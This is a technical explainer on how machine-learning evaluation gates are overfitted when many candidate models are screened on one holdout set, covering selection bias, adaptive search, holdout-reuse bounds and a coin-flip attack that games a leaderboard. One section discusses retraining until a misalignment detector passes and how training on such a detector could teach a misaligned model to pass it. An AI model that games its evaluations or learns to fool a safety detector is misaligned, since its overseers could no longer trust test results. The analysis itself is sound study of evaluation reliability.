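# Overfitting to fixed evaluation gates when many candidate models are screened

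## What an evaluation gate is and how it can be overfitted

An evaluation gate is a fixed rule that determines which machine-learning models advance to the next stage of development or into a live product. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training, score every new model on them, and pass each model whose score reaches a preset threshold. These examples form the *holdout set*, which many authors call the "test set", or the "validation set" when the scores steer a search for better models. A model submitted to the gate is a *candidate*.

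Overfitting usually means that a model has learned quirks of its training data and does worse on other data. Developers can also overfit to a holdout set. If they test enough candidates on the same examples, some will pass because they happen to suit those examples, and those candidates' scores will overstate how well they work.

Gates like this are common. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* documents one that is part of a toolkit for running machine-learning pipelines. The component scores a new model and the currently approved one on the same evaluation data. If the new model meets the developer's criteria, the component marks it "blessed", and the next component may push it to production. The sample configuration requires an accuracy of at least 50% and no drop from the last blessed model. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automating such pipelines, describes a similar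 check before promotion, followed by a trial on live traffic.

Under a simple gate, for example, a classifier goes into production if it correctly labels at least 1,640 of 2,000 holdout examples (82%).

### Holdout score, true score and standard error

A classifier's *holdout score* is the share of the 2,000 examples it gets right. Its *true score* is the share it would get right over the whole population from which the examples came. Users care about the true score, but nobody can observe it directly. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, compare it to the average height of a large population, which has to be estimated from a sample unless everyone is measured.

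How far off is the estimate likely to be? Each example contributes a 1 (right) or a 0 (wrong), and for a classifier with true accuracy p these outcomes have variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent outcomes then has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is the *standard error* of the holdout score. With p = 0.8 and n = 2,000 it comes to √(0.16/2,000) ≈ 0.0089, or about 0.9 percentage points. If developers could draw the 2,000 examples over and over, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would score between about 79.1% and 80.9% in roughly two draws out of three. Extra precision is expensive. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples, here 8,000.

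This classifier ought to fail the gate, and usually does. To pass, it needs a draw that flatters it by two points, a little more than two standard errors. A promotion of that kind, where the true score lies below the threshold, is a *false pass*. A classifier with a true accuracy of 81.5% needs only half a point of luck and will slip through much more often, though it also does less damage when it does. (The gate turns away some good models too. That costs the developer something but puts no weak model into production.)

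The formula accounts for random scatter but assumes that the score is *unbiased*, meaning that over many possible draws of the examples it averages out to the true score. This holds provided the developers chose the classifier without reference to the holdout set. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues attribute the estimate's validity to the predictor's independence from the holdout data. Training on separate data ensures this independence for a first candidate. Once holdout scores influence which model the developers build or choose, the condition fails, and the usual error bar no longer describes the resulting model.

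### Four ways a promoted model can disappoint

Suppose a classifier passes the gate with 82.4% accuracy but gets only 79% right in production. The gap could have different causes, which call for different fixes.

The cause may have been chance selection among many candidates. Suppose a team trains k = 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and fixes the whole list before scoring any of them. Each score, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate. But the gate picks out the high scores, and if the classifiers make mistakes on different examples, some will reach 82% merely because the holdout set happened to suit them. The upward error in the score of a model picked for scoring well is *selection bias*. It arises here even though nobody learned anything from the results or tried to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a problem of false discovery. A 5% limit on the chance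 of a misleading result may be acceptable for one classifier, but it offers little protection when 20 go through the same test.

Adaptive overfitting arises when results come back to the people or programs that make the candidates. *Feedback* is whatever the gate returns after a submission: the full score, a rounded score, a single pass/fail bit, or nothing. In an *adaptive search*, later candidates depend on feedback about earlier ones. For example, an engineer might adjust a classifier, see its holdout score rise from 80.3% to 80.6%, which is six more correct answers, then keep the adjustment and try another. The engineer cannot tell how many of the six reflect a real improvement and how many are luck, so each round can build a little luck into the next candidate. After forty rounds, the classifier may fit those 2,000 examples noticeably better than it fits the population, and that gap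 is *adaptive overfitting*. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) quotes a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart that called this "training on the testing data".

These two cases differ in whether the list of candidates depends on which 2,000 examples the developers drew. The thousand classifiers were fixed in advance, so a different draw would not have changed the list. The engineer would have produced different candidates, since other examples would have rewarded other adjustments. Adaptive search is therefore harder to analyse, because the analysis must cover all the candidates that the search would have produced under other draws, as well as the ones it did produce. Dwork and colleagues point out that the number of these candidates can grow exponentially.

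A model trained on holdout examples can overfit the gate on its first submission. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 examples are also in the training data and the classifier has memorised them. If it gets 80% of the other 1,800 right, its expected score is (1,440 + 200) / 2,000, or 82%. Developers train large language models on so much text that such leaks are hard to rule out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a widely used benchmark of software-engineering tasks as increasingly contaminated. Bugs can have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, describes a campaign in which AI agents ran thousands of experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The evaluation code loaded the wrong split definitions, and 8,730 experiments received scores from a contaminated test set before the fix.

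The remaining possibility is that the gate measured the wrong thing. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the population that the holdout set represents and the one on which people later use or test the model. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of easy cases and 74% of hard ones. If the holdout set contains equal numbers of each, its expected score is 82%. If four in five production cases are hard, its expected accuracy there is 77.2%, and the drop is not due to chance. Zhang and colleagues describe a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease mainly of older men and took its healthy comparison samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and diet, but that would not have helped with real patients.

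The metric can be flawed even when the examples are right. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describe AI agents used at Meta to improve the model that ranks search suggestions. The engineers first had the agents optimise a measure of click prediction, but found that it gave too much weight to trivially predictable results, so gains on it did not reliably carry over to live users. SWE-bench Verified also had flawed scoring, in addition to its contamination. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the dataset, selecting problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken as well.

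Only chance selection and adaptive overfitting require repeated use of the gate; a leak or an unrepresentative holdout set can distort the score of even the first submission. To help distinguish the causes further, the developers can rescore the promoted model on 2,000 new examples from the same population that were kept out of training. The score should fall if selection, feedback or leakage had inflated it, but it will hardly change if the problem is distribution shift, because the new examples are unrepresentative in the same way as the old ones.

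### Why the question presses now

Researchers reused test data heavily long before automation. Hardt and Recht describe a speech-recognition program that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in the 1980s, with shared datasets for measuring progress. Researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. Hardt and Recht add that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. These usually come from many groups over many years, but an automated pipeline lets a single team run a similar number on its own holdout set within weeks.

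In the manual workflow that Google Cloud describes, a team deploys a new model version only a couple of times a year. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that agents at Meta completed 1,097 candidates in 31 days, about 35 a day, and accepted 325 of them. The agents wrote each change as code, launched the training run, read the results and decided whether to keep the change, nominally working on seven candidates at a time. An earlier version of the system, which tried one candidate at a time, had run 64 experiments on the same ranker.

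All 1,097 candidates were scored on the same two fixed evaluation sets, of 131,072 and 55,234 samples, because scores on different examples would have been harder to compare. To be accepted, a candidate had to beat a control run, trained alongside it, by 0.0005 on a weighted measure of prediction error. The engineers derived this margin from the random variation between training runs. It does not account for how many candidates had already been scored on the same examples, and the paper's own checklist includes adaptive overfitting among the risks that the paper does not yet discuss concretely. Engineers also reviewed the final model and tested it on live users, where search volume rose by 0.23%, give or take 0.15. That trial supports the accumulated model as a whole but cannot show which of the 325 acceptances were sound, and Li and colleagues treat them as search decisions.

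Other pipelines run faster and on less data. The dashcam campaign that Li describes completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days, using a dataset of 1,500 videos, of which about 150 were for validation. The campaign measured average precision, but for scale, an accuracy of 80% measured on 150 examples has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. The agents read a leaderboard of the twenty best configurations and their scores before proposing new experiments, so the search was adaptive by design. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes agents at LinkedIn that likewise start from a validated training pipeline and look for improvements through a budgeted series of experiments.

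Practitioners can produce candidate models faster than they can collect labelled data. Hardt and Recht note that collecting such data is difficult and costly, and that in most applications practitioners cannot draw a fresh sample for every model they want to try. The number of candidates per holdout example therefore rises, and it can keep rising as long as computing time is cheaper than labels.

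### What the evidence can measure

Theory and observation seem to disagree about how much harm this does. The worst case for a reused holdout set is bleak, while checks of well-known benchmarks against new data have suggested, in Hardt and Recht's reading, that the effect is more benign. Part of the explanation is that the available kinds of evidence measure different things:

- Calculation and theory give the number of false passes to expect from chance alone, for a given number of candidates k and of examples n, and the worst that a search with feedback can do. They leave open how close real searches come to that worst case.
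- Work on mechanisms for reusing a holdout set, which restrict or blur the feedback, measures how many submissions a set can take before its answers become unreliable.
- Simulated approval gates put a stream of model updates through a rule. The experimenter knows or can closely estimate every true score and so can count false passes, but the count depends on the stream that the experimenter assumed.
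- Replications score existing models on newly collected test sets. They measure the drop that real reuse left behind, mixed with any distribution shift between the old examples and the new.
- Records of competitions show what happened after thousands of real submissions, when the organisers ranked the entrants on a second, secret set. Backtests, which try trading rules on past prices, allow a similar comparison with later returns.
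- Experiments with automated search and AI research agents come closest to the pipelines at Meta and elsewhere. Researchers can vary the number of candidates and the feedback, then compare the holdout scores with scores on data that the search never touched.

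## What chance alone does when thousands of candidates face one threshold

A team that fixes its list of candidates before scoring any cannot overfit adaptively. It can still promote weak models by chance, and the binomial distribution gives the expected number. A candidate passes the gate if it labels at least 1,640 of the 2,000 holdout examples correctly. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% gets 1,600 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 18. It has a 1.29% chance of reaching 1,640, so about 13 out of 1,000 such classifiers pass.

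If we add ten classifiers that ought to pass, with a true accuracy of 83%, each has an 88.8% chance of passing, so about nine do. About 22 models then pass in all, and 13 of them, or 59%, are false passes. The average true accuracy of the 22 is 81.2%, although each scored at least 82%.

An error rate of 1.3% sounds low, but weak candidates outnumber good ones by a hundred to one. Let w be the share of weak candidates in the supply, a the rate at which they pass, and b the rate at which good ones pass. The expected share of false passes among promoted models is then

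w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·b).

The number of candidates, k, does not appear in this ratio. Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, proved that the ratio holds for any number of tests, provided each is an independent draw from the same mix and at least one candidate passes. (If the counts are fixed in advance, such as at 1,000 and 10, it holds only approximately, and the approximation improves as k grows.) So if a team draws one candidate at random from this supply and it passes a single test, the chance that the pass is false is also 59%.

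The false share depends heavily on the mix of good and weak candidates. If one candidate in ten were good, it would drop to about 12%. The accuracy of the weak candidates also matters. A classifier with a true accuracy of 81.5%, only half a point short, passes 29% of the time, so 1,000 of those would produce nearly 300 false passes. Developers can also raise the passing score. If they still want a true accuracy of 82% but require a score of 83%, on average only 0.35 of the 1,000 weak candidates pass and the false share falls to about 6%, but nearly half of the good candidates now fail.

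### What grows with the number of candidates

Other quantities do depend on k. In the table, the ratio stays at a hundred weak candidates for each good one, and the classifiers are assumed to make their mistakes independently.

| Weak candidates (80%) | Good candidates (83%) | Expected false passes | Chance of at least one false pass | Expected false share of promotions | Expected best score among the weak |
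|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 73% | 59% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 | over 99.99% | 59% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 129 | over 99.99% | 59% | 83.4% |

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false approval in a series of tests. It can climb quickly with the number of tests, even when a single error is very unlikely. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. Each entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but with 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

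Which error rate a team should watch depends on how much harm a false pass could do. Storey considers the family-wise rate too strict for work meant to turn up many promising findings, where the share of findings that are false is more informative. That share suits a gate whose passers go on to a live trial. If one bad model in production could do serious harm, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one false pass, which for this gate is already 12% after ten weak candidates.

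### The best of many noisy scores

The last column of the table needs a different calculation. Measure the error in each holdout score in standard errors and treat it as normally distributed. The chance that one score lands more than t standard errors too high is roughly e^(−t²/2), so among k candidates about k·e^(−t²/2) do. That number falls to one when t = √(2 ln k), which suggests that the luckiest of k scores is about

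√(2 ln k) standard errors too high.

The formula gets the growth right but overstates the size. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed the expected maximum by numerical integration. For k = 10,000 it is 3.85, where the formula gives 4.29, and they recommend dropping the approximation unless k is enormous. For k = 1,000 the exact value is 3.24 and the formula gives 3.72. (A simulation in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) arrived at about 3.2.)

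With a standard error of 0.89 points, the best of 1,000 classifiers that are all 80% accurate should therefore score about 2.9 points too high, and the best of 10,000 about 3.4, only half a point more. The size of the holdout set matters more, because quadrupling it halves the whole overestimate. In Møllersen and Holsbø's calculations for classifiers with a true accuracy of 90%, the best of 1,000 scores 92.9% on average with 1,000 test examples, 91.7% with 3,000 and 91.0% with 10,000.

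The total number of test examples can overstate how precise a score is when one class is rare. Møllersen and Holsbø also simulated 1,000 classifiers on 3,000 examples, of which only 51 were positive, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Every classifier had a true AUC of 0.90, but the best observed value averaged 0.956. Most of the noise came from the small number of positives, and having thousands of negatives did little to reduce it.

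The same effect occurs wherever people choose by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied it in business decisions, where a manager picks the option with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of an estimate, and with ten it is 1.54. The *winner's curse* in auctions is closely related, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

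Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the top scorer's expected error (its holdout score minus its true score) is never negative, and is positive whenever chance can change which candidate scores highest. The proof doesn't require errors to be normal or independent. The top scorer's holdout score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, and its true score is no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the truly best candidate's error, which averages zero.

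Inflation is greater when candidates are equally good, because luck alone then decides the winner. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values were evenly spaced. Their paper understated the remaining disappointment. Their 2007 correction gives 0.54 standard deviations when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. Inflation is therefore smaller than the table suggests when candidates' true scores clearly differ.

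### Promoting every passer or only the top scorer

Suppose the team now promotes only the highest scorer among the 1,000 weak and ten good candidates, instead of every candidate that passes the gate. The top weak candidate should score about 82.9%, and the top good one about 84.3%. The highest scorer is a good model in more than 99 draws out of 100, but its score overstates its true performance by about 1.3 points.

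A larger k helps here. With 100 weak candidates and one good one, the promoted top scorer is weak about one time in five. A longer list drawn from the same mix raises the winning score, and a higher score is better evidence of quality. A good candidate is 6.5 times as likely as a weak one to get exactly 1,640 answers right, but because weak candidates are a hundred times as common, a candidate with that score has only a 6% chance of being good. At 1,660 right answers (83%), the likelihood ratio is about 350 and the chance is 78%. Smith and Winkler propose what is in effect the same remedy, which is to treat the estimate as noisy and combine it with prior beliefs. Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know where those prior probabilities should come from.

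Promoting only the top scorer does not prevent a false pass if every candidate is weak. The best of 1,000 weak candidates will almost certainly clear 82%, so the team promotes one false pass instead of 13.

A winner whose score is inflated by chance can also keep better models from replacing it. Møllersen and Holsbø consider 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 3,000 examples, and a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, a difference that would count as statistically significant if only two classifiers were compared. The newcomer has only a 10% chance of matching the expected best score of the others. A gate has this problem if it requires each model to beat the incumbent on the same examples used to select the incumbent. The "no drop" condition in TensorFlow's sample configuration can have it too if the evaluation data stay the same.

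### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Classifiers that share training data or an architecture tend to fail on the same examples. Møllersen and Holsbø use a correlation of 0.36 between any two classifiers, which they derive from the measured similarity of leading image-recognition models. In their example with 1,000 classifiers and 3,000 test examples, this correlation reduces the average inflation of the best score from 1.7 points to 1.4.

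Each classifier's error has a part that all the classifiers share and a part of its own. The shared part reflects whether this particular holdout set is easy or hard for all of them. It moves all the scores together, so it averages out to zero even for the winner. Only the individual part affects which classifier wins, and with correlation ρ its size is √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error. For ρ = 0.36 the factor is 0.8, which reduces the inflation for the best of 1,000 in the running example from 2.9 points to about 2.3. With perfect correlation the inflation would vanish, since a thousand copies of one classifier amount to a single submission.

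Correlation leaves the expected number of false passes at 13, because each weak candidate still has a 1.29% chance of passing, but it makes the actual number vary more from one holdout set to another. Under the same model with ρ = 0.36, about three in ten draws of the holdout set produce no false passes, while about one in 45 produces roughly 100 or more. The share of passes that are false also varies. On a set that is one standard deviation harder than usual for all the classifiers, about eight good candidates and hardly any weak ones pass. On a set that is easier by the same amount, about ten good candidates and 21 weak ones pass.

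A team with one fixed holdout set gets only one of these draws. It cannot tell from the scores alone whether 30 passes come from good models or easy examples. So correlation lowers the average inflation but makes the outcome less predictable. Møllersen and Holsbø find the same in their simulation, where the upper end of the 95% range for the best score still rounds to 92.1%.

### How many examples would be enough

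Instead of calculating how often the gate errs, a team can ask for a holdout set so large that every score is close to the truth. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of independent outcomes, says that one score is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The *union bound* says that the chance of any of several errors is at most the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two for k classifiers chosen without reference to the holdout set: the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for n gives

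n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

To keep scores within one percentage point of their true values (ε = 0.01) with a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), one candidate requires about 18,400 examples, 1,000 candidates about 53,000, and 10,000 candidates about 64,500. Ten thousand times as many candidates need only 3.5 times as much data because the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, k. The union bound does not require independent classifiers, so the guarantee holds however correlated they are.

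The Hoeffding bound is also cautious because it allows for the most variable case, an accuracy of 50%. If the team knows that its classifiers are close to 80%, the normal approximation with the same union bound puts the requirement nearer 6,100 examples for one candidate and 33,000 for 10,000. For the running gate, with 2,000 examples and 1,000 candidates, the Hoeffding bound guarantees only that all scores lie within 5.1 points of the true accuracies. Passing a gate at 82% would then guarantee very little about a model. The logarithm is harder to avoid, because Blum and Hardt proved that, in the worst case, no method of estimating the best score can have an error that shrinks faster than √(ln k / n), even when the classifiers are fixed ahead of time.

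Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a gate on this principle. The team that supplies the holdout set specifies the pass condition, the error tolerance and the number of models to test, and the system calculates how many labels are needed. For a one-point tolerance and 99.99% reliability, the basic version requires about 46,000 labels for one model and 63,000 for 32. They estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 simple examples in a day. In this mode, the system sends the results to an email address that the developers cannot read, because the required sample grows much faster with the number of models if developers see which ones passed.

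### Retraining until a safety screen is passed

The base-rate calculation also applies when the threshold is a safety test. Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training on one* (2025) describes hypothetical developers with a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one with the goals they intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. The developers train a model using a randomly chosen idea, discard it if it fails the test, and repeat until one passes.

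Of all the models trained, 9% are aligned and pass (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are misaligned and pass (0.9 × 0.1). A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the base rate. Getting a passing model takes between five and six training runs on average, but the number of earlier failures doesn't change the 50% figure, because MacDermott assumes that each run is an independent draw, as in Storey's theorem. If the developers add the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects a passing model's chance of being aligned to stay near 10%, because training could then teach a misaligned model to pass.

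One objection is that both the ideas and the tests may be worse than this. MacDermott accepts this, noting that if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned to just 2%.

The independence assumption is easier to challenge. A commenter on the post expects the ideas to succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none will if it turns out to be hard. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, similarly argues that the ideas come from the same community, often the same people, and that successive runs may differ only in a few settings. Each failure should therefore lower the developers' estimate of the base rate.

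Suppose the test and the average base rate of 10% stay the same, but either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, that chance is only 19%, because the ten failures make it about seven times as likely that none of the ideas work as that 20% do. Averaged over all possible run lengths, retraining until something passes yields an aligned model 35% of the time, because the strategy always ends in a pass, even when none of the ideas work and every pass is false. Likewise, when a team using an ordinary gate does not know what share of its candidates are good, a pass after a long run of failures deserves less trust than a pass at the first attempt.

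The reply also argues that developers with a good test and many retries should use the failures to learn which training ideas to abandon, instead of just drawing again from the same list. MacDermott acknowledges that practitioners normally do something like this with validation scores, using the results so far to choose what to try next, and that they can overfit as a result.

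## How feedback lets a search fit the holdout set

About 64,500 holdout examples are enough to keep the scores of 10,000 candidates within one percentage point of their true values, provided the team fixes its list of candidates before scoring any of them. If earlier results influence later candidates, the union bound behind that figure must also cover every candidate the team would have tried had those results been different, and most of these are not among the 10,000.

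Suppose a team submits classifier A. It plans to submit B, a refinement of A, if A passes the gate, and C, a different design, if A fails. The team scores only two classifiers, but the same random draw of holdout examples that let A pass may also inflate B's score. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a classifier the team chose before seeing any holdout results, not to one it chose based on A's result, so a safe bound has to cover A, B and C. Dwork and colleagues call this hidden multiplicity the "garden of forking paths", a name they borrow from Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

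### The tree of possible histories

With a third submission, the search looks like this:

```
1st submission      2nd submission      3rd submission

                                   pass ---- D
                 pass ---- B ----<
                                   fail ---- E
      A ------<
                                   pass ---- F
                 fail ---- C ----<
                                   fail ---- G
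```

The team submits three of seven possible classifiers, and after the third answer there are eight possible histories. In general, the t-th submission could be any of 2^(t−1) candidates, so a search with k submissions has 2^k possible histories and 2^k − 1 possible candidates.

The whole tree exists before anyone scores anything. The team's way of responding to each answer determines it, and the holdout set only decides which path the team follows. Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds for each candidate in the tree, and the union bound can run over all of them. The chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2·2^k·e^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ gives

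n = (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

For k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 35 million examples, some 540 times the requirement for a fixed list. Ten submissions with feedback already need about 53,000, as many as 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, because 2^10 is 1,024. (If only the final candidate's score has to be right, a second holdout set that the search never touches needs just 18,400.)

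The argument also covers searches that make random choices, such as an AI agent sampling its next idea, as long as the randomness is independent of the holdout set. It assumes the gate returns a single pass/fail bit. A full score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so each node has n + 1 branches, and the same calculation overestimates the number of examples needed, giving about a billion for 10,000 submissions. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, a 2026 paper on adaptive queries, gives an error bound of order √(k/n) for suitably rounded scores, which is the same growth as for pass/fail answers.

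### Counting bits instead of submissions

What matters is how much the answers reveal about the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put the argument in terms of description length. If b bits are enough to write down everything the search has learned, it can have arrived at no more than 2^b different states, so feedback multiplies the chance of a misleading score by at most 2^b. The error bound becomes

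ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)),

which grows as the square root of b/n once b is large. For the gate with 2,000 examples, 10 bits give a bound of 5.2 points, 100 bits give 13.5, and 1,000 bits give 42, at which point a score of 82% guarantees almost nothing.

By this measure, some kinds of feedback give away much more about the holdout set than others. An engineer who opens a list showing which of the 2,000 examples one classifier got wrong can learn up to 2,000 bits, as much as 2,000 pass/fail answers could provide. A gate that nearly always returns "fail" gives away little. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% has a 1.29% chance of passing, so its pass/fail result carries only about 0.1 bits on average.

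Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound that takes account of such averages. They measure the mutual information I between the choice of a result and the random errors in all the results that the analyst might have chosen. The average error of the chosen result is then at most

σ√(2I/n),

where σ measures the variability of a single example's outcome (at most 1/2 for right or wrong answers) and I is in natural units, with one bit equal to ln 2. If the team chooses its model without looking at the scores, I is zero and so is the bias. If it picks the best of k equally good candidates with independent errors, I is ln k, and the bound gives the familiar √(2 ln k) standard errors. If one candidate is clearly better than the rest, almost every draw of the examples leads to the same choice, so I is small and the winner's score is nearly unbiased.

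A limit on the average still permits an occasional large error. To rule that out with high confidence, Dwork and colleagues limit a stricter measure, *max-information*, which is the most that any possible answer can change the probability of any possible holdout set.

A short description of the final model also limits overfitting. If a search only sets 12 training options with eight values each, and the data, code and random seed stay fixed, it can produce 8^12, or 2^36, models. About 143,000 holdout examples are then enough to keep every model's score within one percentage point of its true value, no matter how many models the search tries or what feedback it gets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) extends this reasoning to deep networks and finds that popular ones have fairly short descriptions under a suitable measure of length. Agents that write new code for each candidate can reach far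 more models than a search over 12 settings.

### Passing the gate with coin flips

So far these are upper limits, and a real search might never come near them. Blum and Hardt show that a simple one does. Let the correct labels be fair coin tosses, so that no classifier can have a true accuracy other than 50%. The analyst then takes these steps:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses, one guess per holdout example.
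2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, predict whatever most of the kept lists predict.

A kept list agrees with the labels slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√n on average. Because the guesses in different lists are independent, a majority vote of the kept lists amplifies this advantage. The vote's holdout accuracy exceeds 50% by roughly 0.23·√(k/n) when k is well below n, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

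For 2,000 examples, a normal approximation gives the following holdout scores. The middle column is what chance selection alone achieves.

| Random submissions (k) | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.8% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 53.6% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 54.3% | 90% |

After about 5,300 submissions, the vote reaches 82% and passes the gate despite having no skill. By contrast, picking the best of a fixed list of k candidates on a holdout set of n examples produces an error of order √(ln k/n), which grows by only 1.5 percentage points when k increases a hundredfold.

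Blum and Hardt also simulated the procedure against the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. They generated 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to compute public leaderboard scores. The leaderboard increasingly overstated the accuracy of the combined submission, which stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels. The analyst did not need to know which labels the leaderboard used. Moderate rounding of the scores would not have helped either, since the proof still works when each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here.

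The search is barely adaptive, because all the random lists could be submitted at once and only the final vote depends on the results. Limiting a team to two batches of submissions therefore does not protect it from the √(k/n) rate.

An analyst who sees exact scores and controls individual predictions can do better by changing one prediction at a time and keeping the change if the score rises. Each submission reveals one label, so predictions that start as coin flips reach 82% accuracy after about 1,280 submissions and 100% after about 2,000.

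Real developers start with a decent model, which makes fitting the holdout set easier. Suppose a classifier gets 1,400 of 1,600 examples right and can only guess on another 400, for a true accuracy of 80%. If the analyst varies only those guesses and takes the vote, about 80 submissions raise the expected holdout score to 82%.

The vote needs only one bit of feedback per submission, which is whether a list scored above or below the middle. A pass/fail gate set at 82% rarely provides that bit, because almost all random variations on this classifier would fail. The gate reveals the most about the holdout set when candidates already score close to the threshold, where a small lucky change determines whether they pass.

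### How many questions any method can answer

The vote defeats a gate that reports plain holdout scores. A gate could add random noise to each score so that the analyst cannot tell small gains from chance. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout relies on noise. With enough noise, and an error tolerance that does not shrink as n grows, a gate can answer about n² adaptive questions, compared with about n for plain scores.

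Here, a question asks for the average of some quantity over the population, such as a classifier's accuracy. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions from n samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², so adding noise to the answers is already nearly as good as any efficient method can be.

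In both proofs, the analyst works out which examples are in the holdout set by adapting a method for catching film pirates. A studio gives each customer a copy with a different pattern of marks. Pirates who pool their copies can mix the marks they have but cannot reproduce marks they have never seen, so the studio can trace an illegal copy to at least one of them. In the proofs, the holdout examples correspond to the pirates and the gate's answers to the illegal copy. Each of the analyst's questions assigns a value to every member of the population, but the gate's answer is computed only from the values of the holdout examples. Accurate answers must reflect those values, so over many questions the pattern of answers identifies the examples.

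Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers one example at a time, using roughly n² questions for each. Steinke and Ullman's analyst excludes each example as soon as it is identified and continues without starting over, so it finds essentially the whole holdout set in about n² questions total. In both cases, later questions exclude the examples already found, which leaves the gate with less and less relevant data until its answers become inaccurate.

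The cryptography prevents a sophisticated gate from using a question's values outside the gate's sample. Each member of the population has a secret key, and the analyst encrypts the question so that the gate can decrypt only the values for its own examples. An ordinary gate uses only those values even without encryption, because it computes its answer from the candidate's results on the holdout set. Hardt and Ullman call such methods "natural", and the limit holds for them without any cryptographic assumption.

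A gate that adds no noise is easier to defeat. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any deterministic method after about n questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For natural methods, the analyst lists every possible holdout set and repeatedly asks a question that will rule out a constant fraction of the list whatever the answer is, so that soon only one set is left. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a deterministic method can still answer about n² questions if it uses cryptographic pseudorandomness in place of noise, but a gate that reports plain scores does not do this.

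For 2,000 examples, n² is four million, but these results ignore constants and count an answer as accurate if it is within a fixed margin, such as ten points. A one-point margin is far more demanding. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) put the worst-case error with noise at roughly k^(1/4)/√n for k questions and n examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 questions with a one-point error would therefore need about a million examples, while the best lower bound is around 20,000. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) describes closing this gap as a central question in the field.

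### What the proofs assume about the analyst

The hardness results are about an analyst who is trying to make the gate fail and can ask any question, including encrypted ones. In the original proofs, the analyst also designs the population and holds all its secret keys.

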